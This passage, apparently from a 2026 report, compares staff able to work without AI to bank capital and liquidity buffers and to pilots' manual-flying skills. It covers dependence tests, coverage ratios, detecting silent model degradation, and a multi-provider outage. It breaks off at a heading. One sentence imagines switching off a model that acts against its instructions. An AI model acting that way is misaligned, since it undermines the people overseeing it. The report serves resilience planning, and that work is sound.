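# Human fallback capacity as a buffer in tests of dependence on AI

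## What a financial buffer does and what would match it for AI

Human fallback capacity is the work that people can do, to an acceptable standard and for a stated time, without the AI that normally does that work or helps with it. An organisation needs it when an AI system breaks down, when the supplier withdraws the system, or when people have to switch it off because they can't trust its output. Banks hold financial buffers for a similar reason. A buffer is a resource that an institution holds above its normal needs so that it can meet a shock without failing. Regulators set the size of bank buffers and test them. Trained staff, manual procedures and other backups that do not rely on AI might serve as a similar buffer. How far the comparison holds depends on what a financial buffer does.

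Finance is also a reasonable place to look because its firms already use much AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents, though only 2% give them much autonomy, and that three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. These figures are rough because only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they were reporting on themselves.

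These figures also measure use, not dependence. AI dependence is the extent to which a service would fall short if the AI it uses were lost or could not be trusted. A bank might run every fraud alert through a model and depend on it very little, because the analysts who used to do the job still work there and could clear the day's alerts by evening. Another bank might use AI for one step in ten and be unable to operate without it. Telling the two banks apart requires a dependence test, an exercise that removes or degrades AI, on paper or in practice, and measures how much of the service survives. The result is judged against the minimum service, the part of normal output that must continue during a failure.

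### How equity absorbs a loss

Suppose a small bank has lent out £80m, holds £20m in cash and government bonds, and owes its depositors £92m. The £8m difference between what it has and what it owes is equity, the shareholders' stake.

| £m | Loans | Cash and government bonds | Owed to depositors | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 80 | 20 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 2 | 78 | 20 | 92 | 6 |
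| After a loss of 10 | 70 | 20 | 92 | −2 |

If borrowers default on £2m, the bank owns £98m and still owes its depositors £92m, so it can pay them in full and the shareholders lose £2m. If the defaults come to £10m, the bank owns £90m and owes £92m, so the shareholders have nothing left and the depositors, or whoever insures them, are £2m short. Equity is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not a separate reserve of cash. It absorbs the first £8m of any loss.

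Regulators usually express this as the ratio of the highest-quality equity, known as Common Equity Tier 1 or CET1, to risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. Suppose the loans count at 70% of their value and the cash and bonds at zero. The bank then has £56m of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 8/56, or 14.3%. After the £2m loss, the ratio is 6/54.6, or 11.0%.

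### How liquid assets cover 30 days

A bank with plenty of equity can still fail if it can't turn assets such as mortgages into cash quickly enough to pay depositors. Banks therefore need a second buffer, of liquid assets. The international Basel standards measure it with the liquidity coverage ratio, which is the stock of high-quality liquid assets divided by the net cash that would leave the bank over 30 days of stress. In normal times the ratio should be at least 100%.

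Say that households hold £62m of the small bank's deposits and businesses hold £30m. In a bad month, 10% of the household money and 40% of the business money leaves:

Outflows: (10% × £62m) + (40% × £30m) = £6.2m + £12m = £18.2m

Expected loan repayments over the month: £2.2m

Net outflows: £18.2m − £2.2m = £16m

Liquidity coverage ratio: £20m / £16m = 125%

For a month, then, the bank can use its liquid assets to pay everyone who asks without selling any loans, and the managers and the authorities have that time to address the cause. No borrower has defaulted in this example. UK banks have kept their CET1 and liquidity coverage ratios near the levels they reached after the post-crisis reforms, according to Mondaq's *Bank of England published Financial Stability Report and assessment of bank capital*.

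### How a stress test sizes the buffer

The Bank of England assesses how much equity lenders need by modelling how they would fare through several hypothetical bad years. Its 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test covered seven large banks and building societies, which make about 75% of the sector's lending to the UK real economy.

The Bank of England first writes a hypothetical scenario, which is not a forecast. In the 2025 scenario, described in *Stress testing the UK banking system*, a global supply shock leads to a deep recession. UK output falls 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices fall 28% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 8%. The Bank sets the size of its shocks by comparison with historical experience, and makes them harsher where it thinks vulnerabilities have grown.

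The banks and the Bank of England then each estimate the losses, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) breaks them down at the worst point. Bad loans took 3.3 percentage points off the combined CET1 ratio, and trading losses took off 2.0. Misconduct costs took off 0.3, and operational risk, which would normally include a computer system failure, took off 0.1. Income less running costs added 3.3 points, while tax, dividends, growth in risk-weighted assets and similar items took off 1.9. The banks then recovered 0.8 points through actions such as cutting dividends and bonuses. The Bank counted only actions it thought they could carry out in such a recession.

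This took the ratio from 14.5% to a low point of 11.0% in the first year. The Bank compares the low point with a hurdle. The regulatory minimum was 6.2%, or 7.8% with the extra buffer for banks whose failure would do the most damage, and the Bank expects to use the higher figure in future tests. The banks' low point was 3.2 points above 7.8%, a margin of about £60bn.

Adding the 3.5-point fall to the 7.8% hurdle gives 11.3%, the starting level at which the banking system would have ended exactly at the hurdle. The Bank of England (2025) uses the results to inform the buffers it sets for the system and for each bank. About £45bn of the £60bn margin came from capital that the banks already held above their requirements when the test began. This matters for staff because cost-cutting programmes tend to remove those beyond the required number first.

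The banks in the test had to assume that they would keep meeting demand from creditworthy borrowers, with UK lending growing by more than 6.5% over the scenario. Otherwise a bank could pass by turning borrowers away. A test of dependence on AI should have a similar rule, since staff have not covered the service if they keep up with the queue only because the firm has stopped taking new customers.

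Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* objected that changes to the exercise had made it milder, and that the Bank had judged it against the lower line of 6.2%. The objection about the line matters little, because every bank would also have cleared its higher hurdle. The objection about severity is stronger. The fall was 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 in the 2019 test. A fall of 5.2 points would still have left the system at 9.3%, but it would have raised the required starting point from 11.3% to 13.0%, so whoever writes the scenario decides a large part of the buffer.

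The same steps carry over to a dependence test fairly directly.

| Step | 2025 bank capital test | Dependence test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Deep recession, UK output down 5% | AI unavailable or unreliable for a stated time |
| Projected loss | 3.5 points of CET1 ratio | Work that the AI did and that now waits or goes wrong |
| Low point | 11.0% | Lowest level of service that people manage to sustain |
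| Hurdle | 7.8% | Minimum service |

The scenario is probably the hardest row to fill in. The Bank can compare an imagined recession with many real ones, but there are far fewer recorded cases of firms losing an AI system they relied on.

### Where the analogy bends

Capital determines who bears the loss after borrowers default, but it does not prevent defaults. Fallback staff act earlier and can prevent some of the loss. Suppose the model that screens a bank's payments goes down at nine in the morning and forty people are screening by hand at eleven. Most of the day's payments still go out, and much of the loss shareholders would have borne never arises. Fallback staff are therefore more like liquid assets than capital, since liquid assets keep a service running through a bad period and are worth little if they arrive late. The bank still needs equity to cover the staff's mistakes and losses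 from the work they do not get to, such as compensation for late payments.

Even liquidity is only a loose match for human capacity. A treasurer can pay out the whole £20m on the first morning, but people can only work at a limited rate. If each of the forty can screen 200 payments a day, they can do 8,000 on Monday and 40,000 by Friday, but they can't do 40,000 on Monday. They also get tired. A human reserve therefore has both a speed and an endurance, and neither can be worked out from the other.

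Money is interchangeable, too. A bond that a bank bought to cover household withdrawals works just as well when a business withdraws its deposit. But a mortgage underwriter cannot read X-rays and probably cannot screen payments either, so a firm that relies on AI for six tasks cannot simply pool its human reserve the way it pools its cash. It has to keep people for each task or pay to train some of them in several.

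A financial reserve also stays usable while it sits idle, even though the price of a government bond changes. People who stop doing a task, however, can lose the ability to do it, which is known as deskilling. This difference partly favours the human reserve, because using a skill helps to maintain it, while spending cash leaves less of it. An exercise in which staff work without the AI may therefore maintain their skills as well as measure them.

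A reserve of people is harder to manage for two further reasons. The treasurer can check the value of the bonds every morning, but a list of twenty trained people gives little indication of whether they could do a full day's manual work or a third of it. And a solvent bank that runs short of cash can borrow from the central bank, which can create the money, but nobody can create experienced underwriters at short notice.

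### What the authorities test

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises UK financial policy, accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI and told them to start AI-specific stress tests. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* described the purpose as preparing firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. This differs from a dependence test because in such a shock the AI is still running and its actions cause the problem.

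The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), rejecting the "wait and see" charge and listing the work under way. Bank staff were analysing scenarios for the economy and core financial markets that might follow from AI investment and adoption. They were working with authorities abroad on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd (all buy or sell together). They were also working to bring AI scenarios into cyber and operational tests. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) fairly described the letter as being about scenario analysis and simulations.

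In the letter, none of this includes operating without AI. Breeden does list operational risk from AI providers among the four AI concerns of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's body for system-wide risk. Breeden also says that the Treasury could designate an AI provider as a "critical third party", and so bring it under direct oversight, if its failure would threaten financial stability. Such oversight may make outages rarer or shorter, but it doesn't show a bank what its own staff could do during one. Only the operational tests might cover that question, and the letter gives no detail on them.

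The Bank's position has since shifted. In July the governor answered a second letter from the Committee, about frontier AI (the most capable models) and cybersecurity. In that reply, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) wrote that system-wide cyber stress tests would probably need to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once. He also raised the possibility that critical services should have a "stand-in facility" able to deliver a minimum level of service, which is very nearly the notion of minimum service used here for AI. But the danger in the letter is an attacker armed with AI, and a stand-in facility sounds more like backup computers than people, which would make it a technical fallback rather than a human one.

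The newest plans date from late November. *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario. In December, the authorities are due to rehearse how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. The 2027 test will examine AI-related operational disruption and how firms restore their services. That could include the loss of a large AI supplier, though the emphasis is plainly on cyber attack. The article also mentions an industry-wide simulation in October, in which firms dealt with disruption at a global cloud provider. Three suppliers hold so much of the sector's computing that such an outage could also disable much of its AI, so this may be the closest the sector has come to an exercise in losing AI.

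There is a case for using the room in the 2027 scenario. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) gives a similar warning about heavy reliance on a few suppliers.

Testing for a market shock is separate from testing dependence on AI, because a crash in AI shares could leave every model that a bank uses running as before. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, but that nothing had been decided. These exercises follow a shock through many kinds of firm at once. The current one, on private markets, already assumes a fall in AI valuations and a setback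 to AI development.

The authorities have tests, or plans for tests, of falling AI valuations, AI-assisted attacks and cloud outages. None of the plans described in these letters and reports involves staff taking over the AI's work and measuring how much they get done. Cyber tests mostly concern how soon systems come back, rather than the hours or weeks before then that a dependence test would cover.

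### Six conditions for a working buffer

Decades of argument and several crises have shaped what regulators require of financial buffers, and these requirements can be summarized as six conditions. A human reserve that fails any one of them is not much of a buffer, however large it is on paper.

1. It covers the failures that matter. Liquid assets help with withdrawals and do nothing about bad loans. Likewise, staff who can step in when an AI stops may be no help in a silent degradation, where the AI keeps answering but its answers get worse, because nobody knows that it is time to step in.

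2. It is ready when needed. A bank cannot count its head office as a liquid asset, however much the building is worth. For people the thing to watch is mobilisation time, the time between losing the AI and having them working at their full manual rate.

3. It is large enough. The test is the coverage ratio: human fallback capacity divided by the minimum service over the same period, a rough cousin of the liquidity ratio above.

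4. It is affordable. More capital pushes up the cost of borrowing, and the Financial Policy Committee weighs that against rarer and cheaper crises. On that reckoning it lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital, a slightly wider measure than CET1, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* explains. Trained people draw wages every month whether or not anything fails.

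5. It does not fail with everyone else's. Banks that all sell the same bonds on the same day get a poor price for them. Firms that lose the same AI supplier on the same morning may all ring the same agency for the same contractors, or all switch to a second model that runs in the same data centre.

6. It can be used and rebuilt. Banks have proved reluctant to draw on their buffers, and in July 2026 UK authorities proposed changes to make them easier to use, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported. A manager may hesitate just as long before pulling the best people off their ordinary jobs, and after two weeks of manual work those people will need rest before anyone can count them as a reserve again.

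## Choosing which services need a human fallback and against what failures

A dependence test begins with a list of the services that use AI, because testers need to know what work people would have to take over before they can judge whether a reserve is large enough or ready soon enough. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a University of Oxford paper written for regulated firms, warns that such lists are often incomplete. A vendor's product may include AI, or a delivery team may add it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the list. The teams that check whether a model is accurate and fair also rarely use the same list as the teams that keep services running. A model can pass all of those checks even if the firm has no other way to do the work.

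For each service, the firm writes down the minimum service, the impact tolerance and whatever could carry the work without the AI. The impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption that the firm judges acceptable, and the firm sets it in advance. A bank's list might begin like this, with invented figures:

| Service | Normal day | Minimum service | Impact tolerance | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
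| Screening payments | 10,000 payments | 6,000 urgent payments | 4 hours | 40 analysts, 200 payments a day each |
| Answering customers | 5,000 queries | 1,000 queries about lost cards and blocked accounts | 2 hours | 30 contact-centre staff, 50 queries a day each |
| Deciding on mortgages | 200 applications | 40 with a close deadline | 5 days | Underwriters |
| Summarising internal meetings | 300 meetings | None | Not needed | Nobody |

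The forty analysts can screen 8,000 payments a day against a minimum of 6,000, a coverage ratio of 133%. If they need two hours to assemble, they also meet the four-hour tolerance. If the tolerance were one hour, they would arrive too late, and hiring another forty would not help. The meeting summaries need no fallback, and identifying such uses early keeps the bank from spending money to protect them. The bank should set the minimum service before it counts its staff, or it will be tempted to set the minimum at whatever the staff can manage.

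### Criticality and substitutability

Shelby sorts each use of AI by two properties. Criticality is how much the AI contributes to an important service, and so how badly its failure would eat into the impact tolerance. Substitutability is how easily the firm could keep the service going without that AI, and it has three classes:

- Substitutable: the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
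- Degradable: the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, on a reduced or non-AI path such as manual work or a fixed set of rules.
- Irreducible: no workable fallback exists, and the service stops when the AI does.

Combining the two properties gives four tiers.

| | High criticality | Low criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | Tier 1: get assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and work to create a substitute | Tier 3: contain and monitor, in case the use spreads into critical services |
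| Degradable | Tier 2: set a tolerance for working without the AI and rehearse the fallback | No tier given |
| Substitutable | Tier 2: the same treatment | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring |

Shelby's scheme assigns no tier to uses in the empty cell. Treating them as Tier 4 seems safe, because little depends on them and a non-AI path exists.

In Shelby's contact-centre example, a firm uses a language-model assistant to answer customers' first questions. The assistant is highly critical, but it belongs in Tier 2 because the firm still employs enough contact-centre staff to handle the volume. The danger is that managers will later cut the contact centre because it has little to do. In the invented bank, thirty staff could answer 1,500 queries a day, or 150% of the minimum. Cutting them to twelve would lower the ratio to 60% and move the assistant towards Tier 1 without anyone deciding that it should,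 and customers would notice nothing until the assistant failed.

Shelby's second case is a firm that replaces a fixed set of rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the rules and has no other non-AI path, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Without any outage, it might drift until it lets bad payments through or blocks good ones. The firm can accept that exposure openly and manage it, or pay to make the model degradable, for instance by keeping the old rules up to date as a technical fallback.

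The list also needs a column for the provider. Shelby describes a firm where one provider supplies the customer assistant, several internal tools and the document analysis for new customers. Perhaps no single use is critical, but if the provider failed, they would all stop at once.

The framework's rule about evidence is its most useful part for a dependence test. Shelby argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced" is no control. A human path counts only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. Otherwise the firm should class the AI as irreducible, whatever its register shows. Shelby's examples are stylised, and the paper has no data on how many documented fallbacks lack resources. This gap matters little when a fallback has no staff, because nobody is there to do the work. The rule is less helpful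 when a process has half the staff and some of the skill, where the coverage ratio is more informative than a class.

A larger difficulty is that a service's class depends on what has gone wrong. A contact centre might cope without its AI for an afternoon but fail in the third week. A second model from the same provider helps if one model breaks, but not if the provider closes the firm's account. The firm therefore has to assess substitutability separately for a short outage, a silent degradation, the loss of a provider, and a model that people must switch off because they cannot trust it.

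### Short outages

Short outages are common. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records raised errors over three and three-quarter hours on 16 July, with most of the errors in the first hour. Three days later, cloud infrastructure maintenance disrupted ChatGPT for just under an hour (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on its fourth incident in four days by 25 July.

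In a short outage, the usefulness of a human fallback depends on its mobilisation time. Analysts who need two hours to assemble would have been no use on 19 July, and the bank would have done better to hold the payments and clear the queue afterwards. But nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. The latest time to call people in, measured from the failure, is the impact tolerance minus the mobilisation time, which is two hours for the payment analysts.

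The outage of 23 July shows how difficult this can be. OpenAI (2026) reported that a network maintenance failure at one of its infrastructure providers caused errors from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. A bank following the rule would have called its analysts at 9:44 and had them working at 11:44. Service first recovered at 11:16, but the provider's automatic defences against traffic-flooding attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, and full recovery came only at 2:26 p.m. A manager who cancelled the call at 11:16 would have had to call the analysts again. In another July outage, OpenAI restored service by undoing a faulty configuration update, but a separate bug then caused a second period of errors. Staff should probably stay in place for a while after an AI comes back.

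### Silent degradation

Silent degradation is the hardest of these failures for a human reserve to cover, because the reserve sits idle until somebody notices the problem. In Shelby's example, a firm uses a model to decide on credit applications, then moves into a new group of customers, for whom the model's decisions gradually become less accurate. The model still scores every application on time, so the firm never breaches a tolerance that counts only hours of downtime. Engineers use the term "grey failure" for a fault that leaves a component neither working properly nor plainly broken.

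Noticing that a model has started making more errors takes more labour than one might expect. Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases a day and its error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Staff recheck 100 random cases a day. On average they find two errors a day before the change and four after it, but the daily count varies so much by chance that an alarm set at four errors would go off falsely about one day in seven. With the alarm set at six errors, a false alarm comes about once in 65 working days, but staff have only a 21% chance each day of catching the real change. Catching it takes nearly five days on average, by which time the model has made more than 900 extra wrong decisions.

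Rechecking 500 cases a day and setting the alarm at 18 errors gives about a 70% chance of catching the change on the first day, with false alarms about as rare. At five minutes a case and seven hours a day, this takes six people instead of just over one. The firm has to pay them year-round, even in years when nothing goes wrong, though the rechecking gives them practice.

The calculation also assumes that staff can tell the right answer at the time. With a loan, nobody knows until the borrower repays or defaults. The nearest substitute is an underwriter's own judgement, and underwriters should form it before they see the model's answer, or they may just agree with the model.

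Software can do part of the monitoring. Shelby recommends tracking changes in the incoming cases, running test cases with known answers through the model, and setting in advance the error level at which the firm treats the model as failed. A fixed set of test cases should work well for detecting changes that a provider makes to its model without notice. It would miss the problem in the credit example, where the customers change but the model stays the same. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when a firm reaches the model through an outside provider. Much of the financial sector's most important AI comes from such providers.

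Once the alarm goes off, people must handle new cases and also review earlier decisions to find the bad ones. In the example, that means 10,000 new cases a day, or at least the urgent ones, and about 50,000 decisions from the previous five days.

### Losing a provider and switching off a model

A provider might close a firm's account in a dispute, withdraw a model or go out of business. The loss could last for weeks or be permanent, so the people who take over need endurance more than speed. They have to keep the minimum service going until the firm has moved to another provider.

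The minimum service also rises the longer a failure lasts. The invented bank can put off 160 of its 200 daily mortgage applications for an afternoon without harm, but after a month many of those applications will have deadlines. A firm should therefore set one minimum for the first day and higher ones for the first week and the first month. It can also negotiate a notice period with its provider to gain time to train people before it needs them.

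Switching off a model that still works is a different problem because someone has to decide to do it. A firm might do so after learning that attackers can manipulate the model or that it acts against its instructions. The firm can choose the time, and can assemble staff first unless each hour of delay does harm. But it also has to doubt the model's earlier work, related models, and any tools staff would use in the fallback that run on the same model.

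Switching off a model is much easier for a firm that has somewhere else to send the work. A firm with no fallback has a strong reason to keep running a model it distrusts and to doubt the evidence against it. A human reserve may therefore be useful even in years when nobody uses it, because it makes switching off the model a realistic option.

### A second model or people

For a short outage or the loss of a provider, a second model from another company is usually the better fallback. Software can redirect the work within seconds, and the second model can handle all 10,000 payments instead of only the urgent 6,000. It costs little on standby and does not tire. Shelby advises firms to put a layer of software between their systems and the model so that they can change providers without rebuilding everything. The firm still has to test its instructions on the second model and make sure it will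 have enough capacity if other customers switch on the same day. A fixed set of rules is cruder than a model, but it can run on the firm's own computers and its behaviour changes only when somebody edits it.

The main reason to use people as a fallback is their independence from the model. A faulty update in a data centre does not disable forty analysts. When the firm distrusts a model, they can judge its past decisions without relying on another model, which may have learned from similar data and make some of the same mistakes. They can also handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But analysts still need the bank's network and case files, and if they use an AI assistant to read those files, an outage that stops the payment model may also stop their work.

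The benefit of this independence depends on how often two providers fail together. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, their outages overlap for about 13 minutes a year. If a shared cause accounts for a fifth of each one's downtime, they overlap for about nine hours a year, roughly forty times as long.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

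On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all down at the same time. Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and Pulsetic's copies of the companies' status entries, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) and *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

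| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 13:25 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | By 16:55 | A routing error, then a further period of errors |

All three services had trouble for roughly an hour and a half, though none was down for everyone. Pulsetic reproduces what Anthropic called an exhaustive list of the affected Claude models, so a customer could perhaps have kept working with a Claude model not on the list. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found that Google had not acknowledged any.

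Claude and Grok compete for customers but share some infrastructure. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25bn a month, Constantin reported in June in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The contract also covers the newer Colossus 2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

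The Claude and Grok failures began within minutes of each other, so they quite likely shared a cause, but Xinhua found no public confirmation of one. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later, and the company gave a different explanation, so it may have been a coincidence. Either way, a firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have lost both, and it could not have foreseen this from the names on its two contracts.

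A firm should therefore regularly ask its providers where their models run. Anthropic can end the SpaceX contract on three months' notice, IT之家 reports, so the overlap could shrink quickly. It could also grow. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Elon Musk suggested in November that Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts of computing from SpaceX.

The outage is good evidence against treating rival providers as independent, but weaker evidence for keeping a large human reserve. In London, Claude's errors began at about 2:25 in the afternoon and ended at 5:16. Analysts who needed two hours to mobilise would have worked for less than an hour, and a service that could tolerate a four-hour outage could have waited. The case for a human reserve is much stronger if a joint failure lasts for days or a fault makes several models untrustworthy at once.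 A critical service could sensibly switch to a second model first, and keep enough of the firm's own staff to provide the minimum service if that model fails too.

### When people cannot take over

Some AI work cannot be handed to human staff, however many are in reserve. A shopper at a till needs a card payment approved in about a second, and no analyst can work that fast. A bank that handles two million card payments a day would need 10,000 people to check them all if each person checked 200. Sometimes the AI is also better than the staff. Shelby cites a joint warning from UK authorities in May 2026 that the most capable models already outperform a skilled practitioner at cyber work, and are faster and cheaper. A firm that defends its network with such a model cannot get the same protection from its own analysts.

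One answer is to stop the service safely. The firm decides beforehand what happens to work in progress, who can authorise exceptions, what customers hear and how the service restarts. For payments, it must choose whether the system releases, rejects or holds them when the model fails, because otherwise the software's default setting will apply. Stopping also takes people, since customers will call and some cases will be urgent. It works only where the impact tolerance is longer than the stop, so a bank can pause mortgage decisions for a day but can hardly do the same with card payments.

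Where stopping a service entirely would do too much harm, rules and people can sometimes share the work. The bank could use a simple rule to approve small card payments to familiar shops, decline the riskiest payments and hold 0.5% of the total for a person to check. That leaves 10,000 cases a day, which fifty analysts could handle. More fraud would get through than with the model, so the bank should set a limit on losses and stop the service if it reaches it.

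If neither approach keeps the service within its tolerance, the firm can limit its dependence on AI. It can keep the old system until another fallback works, or permanently keep part of the work off the AI. It can also cap the volume. Suppose AI makes payment screening so cheap that the bank takes on more business, and the minimum service grows from 6,000 payments a day to 16,000. The same forty analysts would then cover 50% of the minimum instead of 133%, even though the bank has not dismissed anyone. A cap based on what the fallback can handle would prevent this, but the bank would probably lose business to competitors without a cap.

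## How aviation keeps pilots able to fly without automation

The 133% coverage ratio for the forty payment analysts assumes that each can still screen 200 payments a day by hand. If a model has done the screening for two years, they may have slowed down. Their skill factor is the share of a fully practised manual work rate that they can still reach at acceptable quality, and it must be at least 75% for them to cover the minimum of 6,000 payments. Airlines have had a similar problem for decades. Autopilots do most of the flying, but pilots must be able to take over at any moment, so regulators require some practice and researchers have tested what pilots can still do without automation.

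### Two meanings of manual reversion

Manual reversion, in the strict sense, means controlling an aircraft mechanically after its powered controls fail. Hydraulics normally move the control surfaces of a large jet because the forces on them are too great for a pilot to handle comfortably. If a Boeing 737 loses hydraulic pressure, its pilots can still move the ailerons and elevators through cables, using their own strength. People also use the term loosely for ordinary hand-flying, in which a pilot switches off the autopilot while the hydraulics and computers keep working. Airline pilots hand-fly on nearly every trip, but most will never need manual reversion in the strict sense.

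Many newer aircraft have no mechanical reversion. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to the machinery that moves the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, as first built, kept a mechanical link to the rudder and the adjustable tailplane so that the crew could hold the aircraft fairly steady while restarting the flight-control computers if all of them failed. On the A380 and A350, Airbus replaced that link with an electrical backup, a separate control module with its own power supply. The Boeing 787 also lacks the backup cables of the older 777. Cables and pulleys are heavy, take up space and need regular inspection. An aircraft on an electrical backup can also handle more normally than one on a mechanical link.

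The backup is dissimilar, meaning engineers built it differently from the main computers so that one design fault should not disable both. It is a technical fallback, much like a second AI model from another company. It only gives the pilots back their controls, and somebody still has to fly the aircraft, so hand-flying matters more for a human reserve than the cables do.

### Rules on practice and testing

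Under US and European rules, airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft they fly or in an approved simulator. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) note in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that, outside the airlines, a US pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility. The limit for flying on instruments, which takes more mental work, is six months.

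The difference reflects research on forgetting. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations. Rules should therefore require more frequent practice for skills that fade faster, and a single interval for a whole job will probably be too long for some of its skills.

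Airline pilots in the US and Europe also take yearly proficiency checks, partly in simulators (Leonidov, 2025, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*). But no rule requires sustained manual practice between checks, and examiners usually assess hand-flying briefly, as part of a longer exercise. The 90-day rule adds little practice, since a pilot can make the required three landings with only a few minutes of hand-flying.

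Leonidov models the loss of skill with a simple curve:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R(0) is the skill level just after practice, t is the time since then, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets the lowest acceptable level at 80% of the starting skill, which a pilot reaches at t = 0.223/λ. If skill fades at 5% a month, that takes about four and a half months. A yearly check would be frequent enough only if the rate were below 1.9% a month and the check fully restored the skill. At the same 5% rate, the payment analysts would fall to their 75% limit in under six months.

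The curve shows how much depends on λ, but there is little evidence for any particular value. Leonidov takes one rate from Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and so could not have measured a rate of decline. A firm that wants to use the curve would have to test its own staff at least twice, some months apart, with no manual practice in between.

### Practising on ordinary flights

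The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wants pilots to practise flying without automation on normal flights as well as in simulators. In Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), it asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for this. The circular has no legal force, although some of the manoeuvres it lists, such as recovering from a stall, come from binding training rules.

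The FAA recommends that pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and perhaps an entire flight. It also suggests they practise with different parts of the automation switched off, since automation can fail partially. The captain decides when conditions are suitable, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also asks airlines to help relief pilots on long flights maintain their flying skills, since they may spend little time at the controls.

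The FAA warns that many of the exercises required in simulator sessions are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a hand-flown approach from 20 miles out with no automatic thrust and no guidance from the instruments or air traffic control. Similarly, a bank that rehearses the same outage every spring with the same sample of payments might not measure its staff's underlying skill.

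The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin that is also not mandatory, it encourages manual flying but wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board. EASA found that airline policies in Europe ranged from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible. It recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to monitor whether manual flying makes flights less precise.

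That monitoring may discourage the practice it is supposed to make safe. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines that the training specialist Sunjoo Advani presented. Respondents said pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear that a small deviation will show up in the data and make them look bad. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on passenger flights, and 30% of those surveyed admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. The percentages are rough because the survey is small and its respondents were training managers and chief pilots rather than a sample of ordinary pilots. The fear of being monitored is plausible, though, and would apply equally to a clinician or analyst whose unaided errors went into a performance review.

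Advani also described a senior examiner who had trouble flying straight and level in direct law, a mode in which a fly-by-wire aircraft's computers pass on the pilot's inputs without their usual corrections. An aircraft's backup can therefore work but still be hard for its crew to use. A working group of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had already concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills, as Massy-Beresford and Broderick reported in *ICAO Study*.

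### Sixteen pilots without their automation

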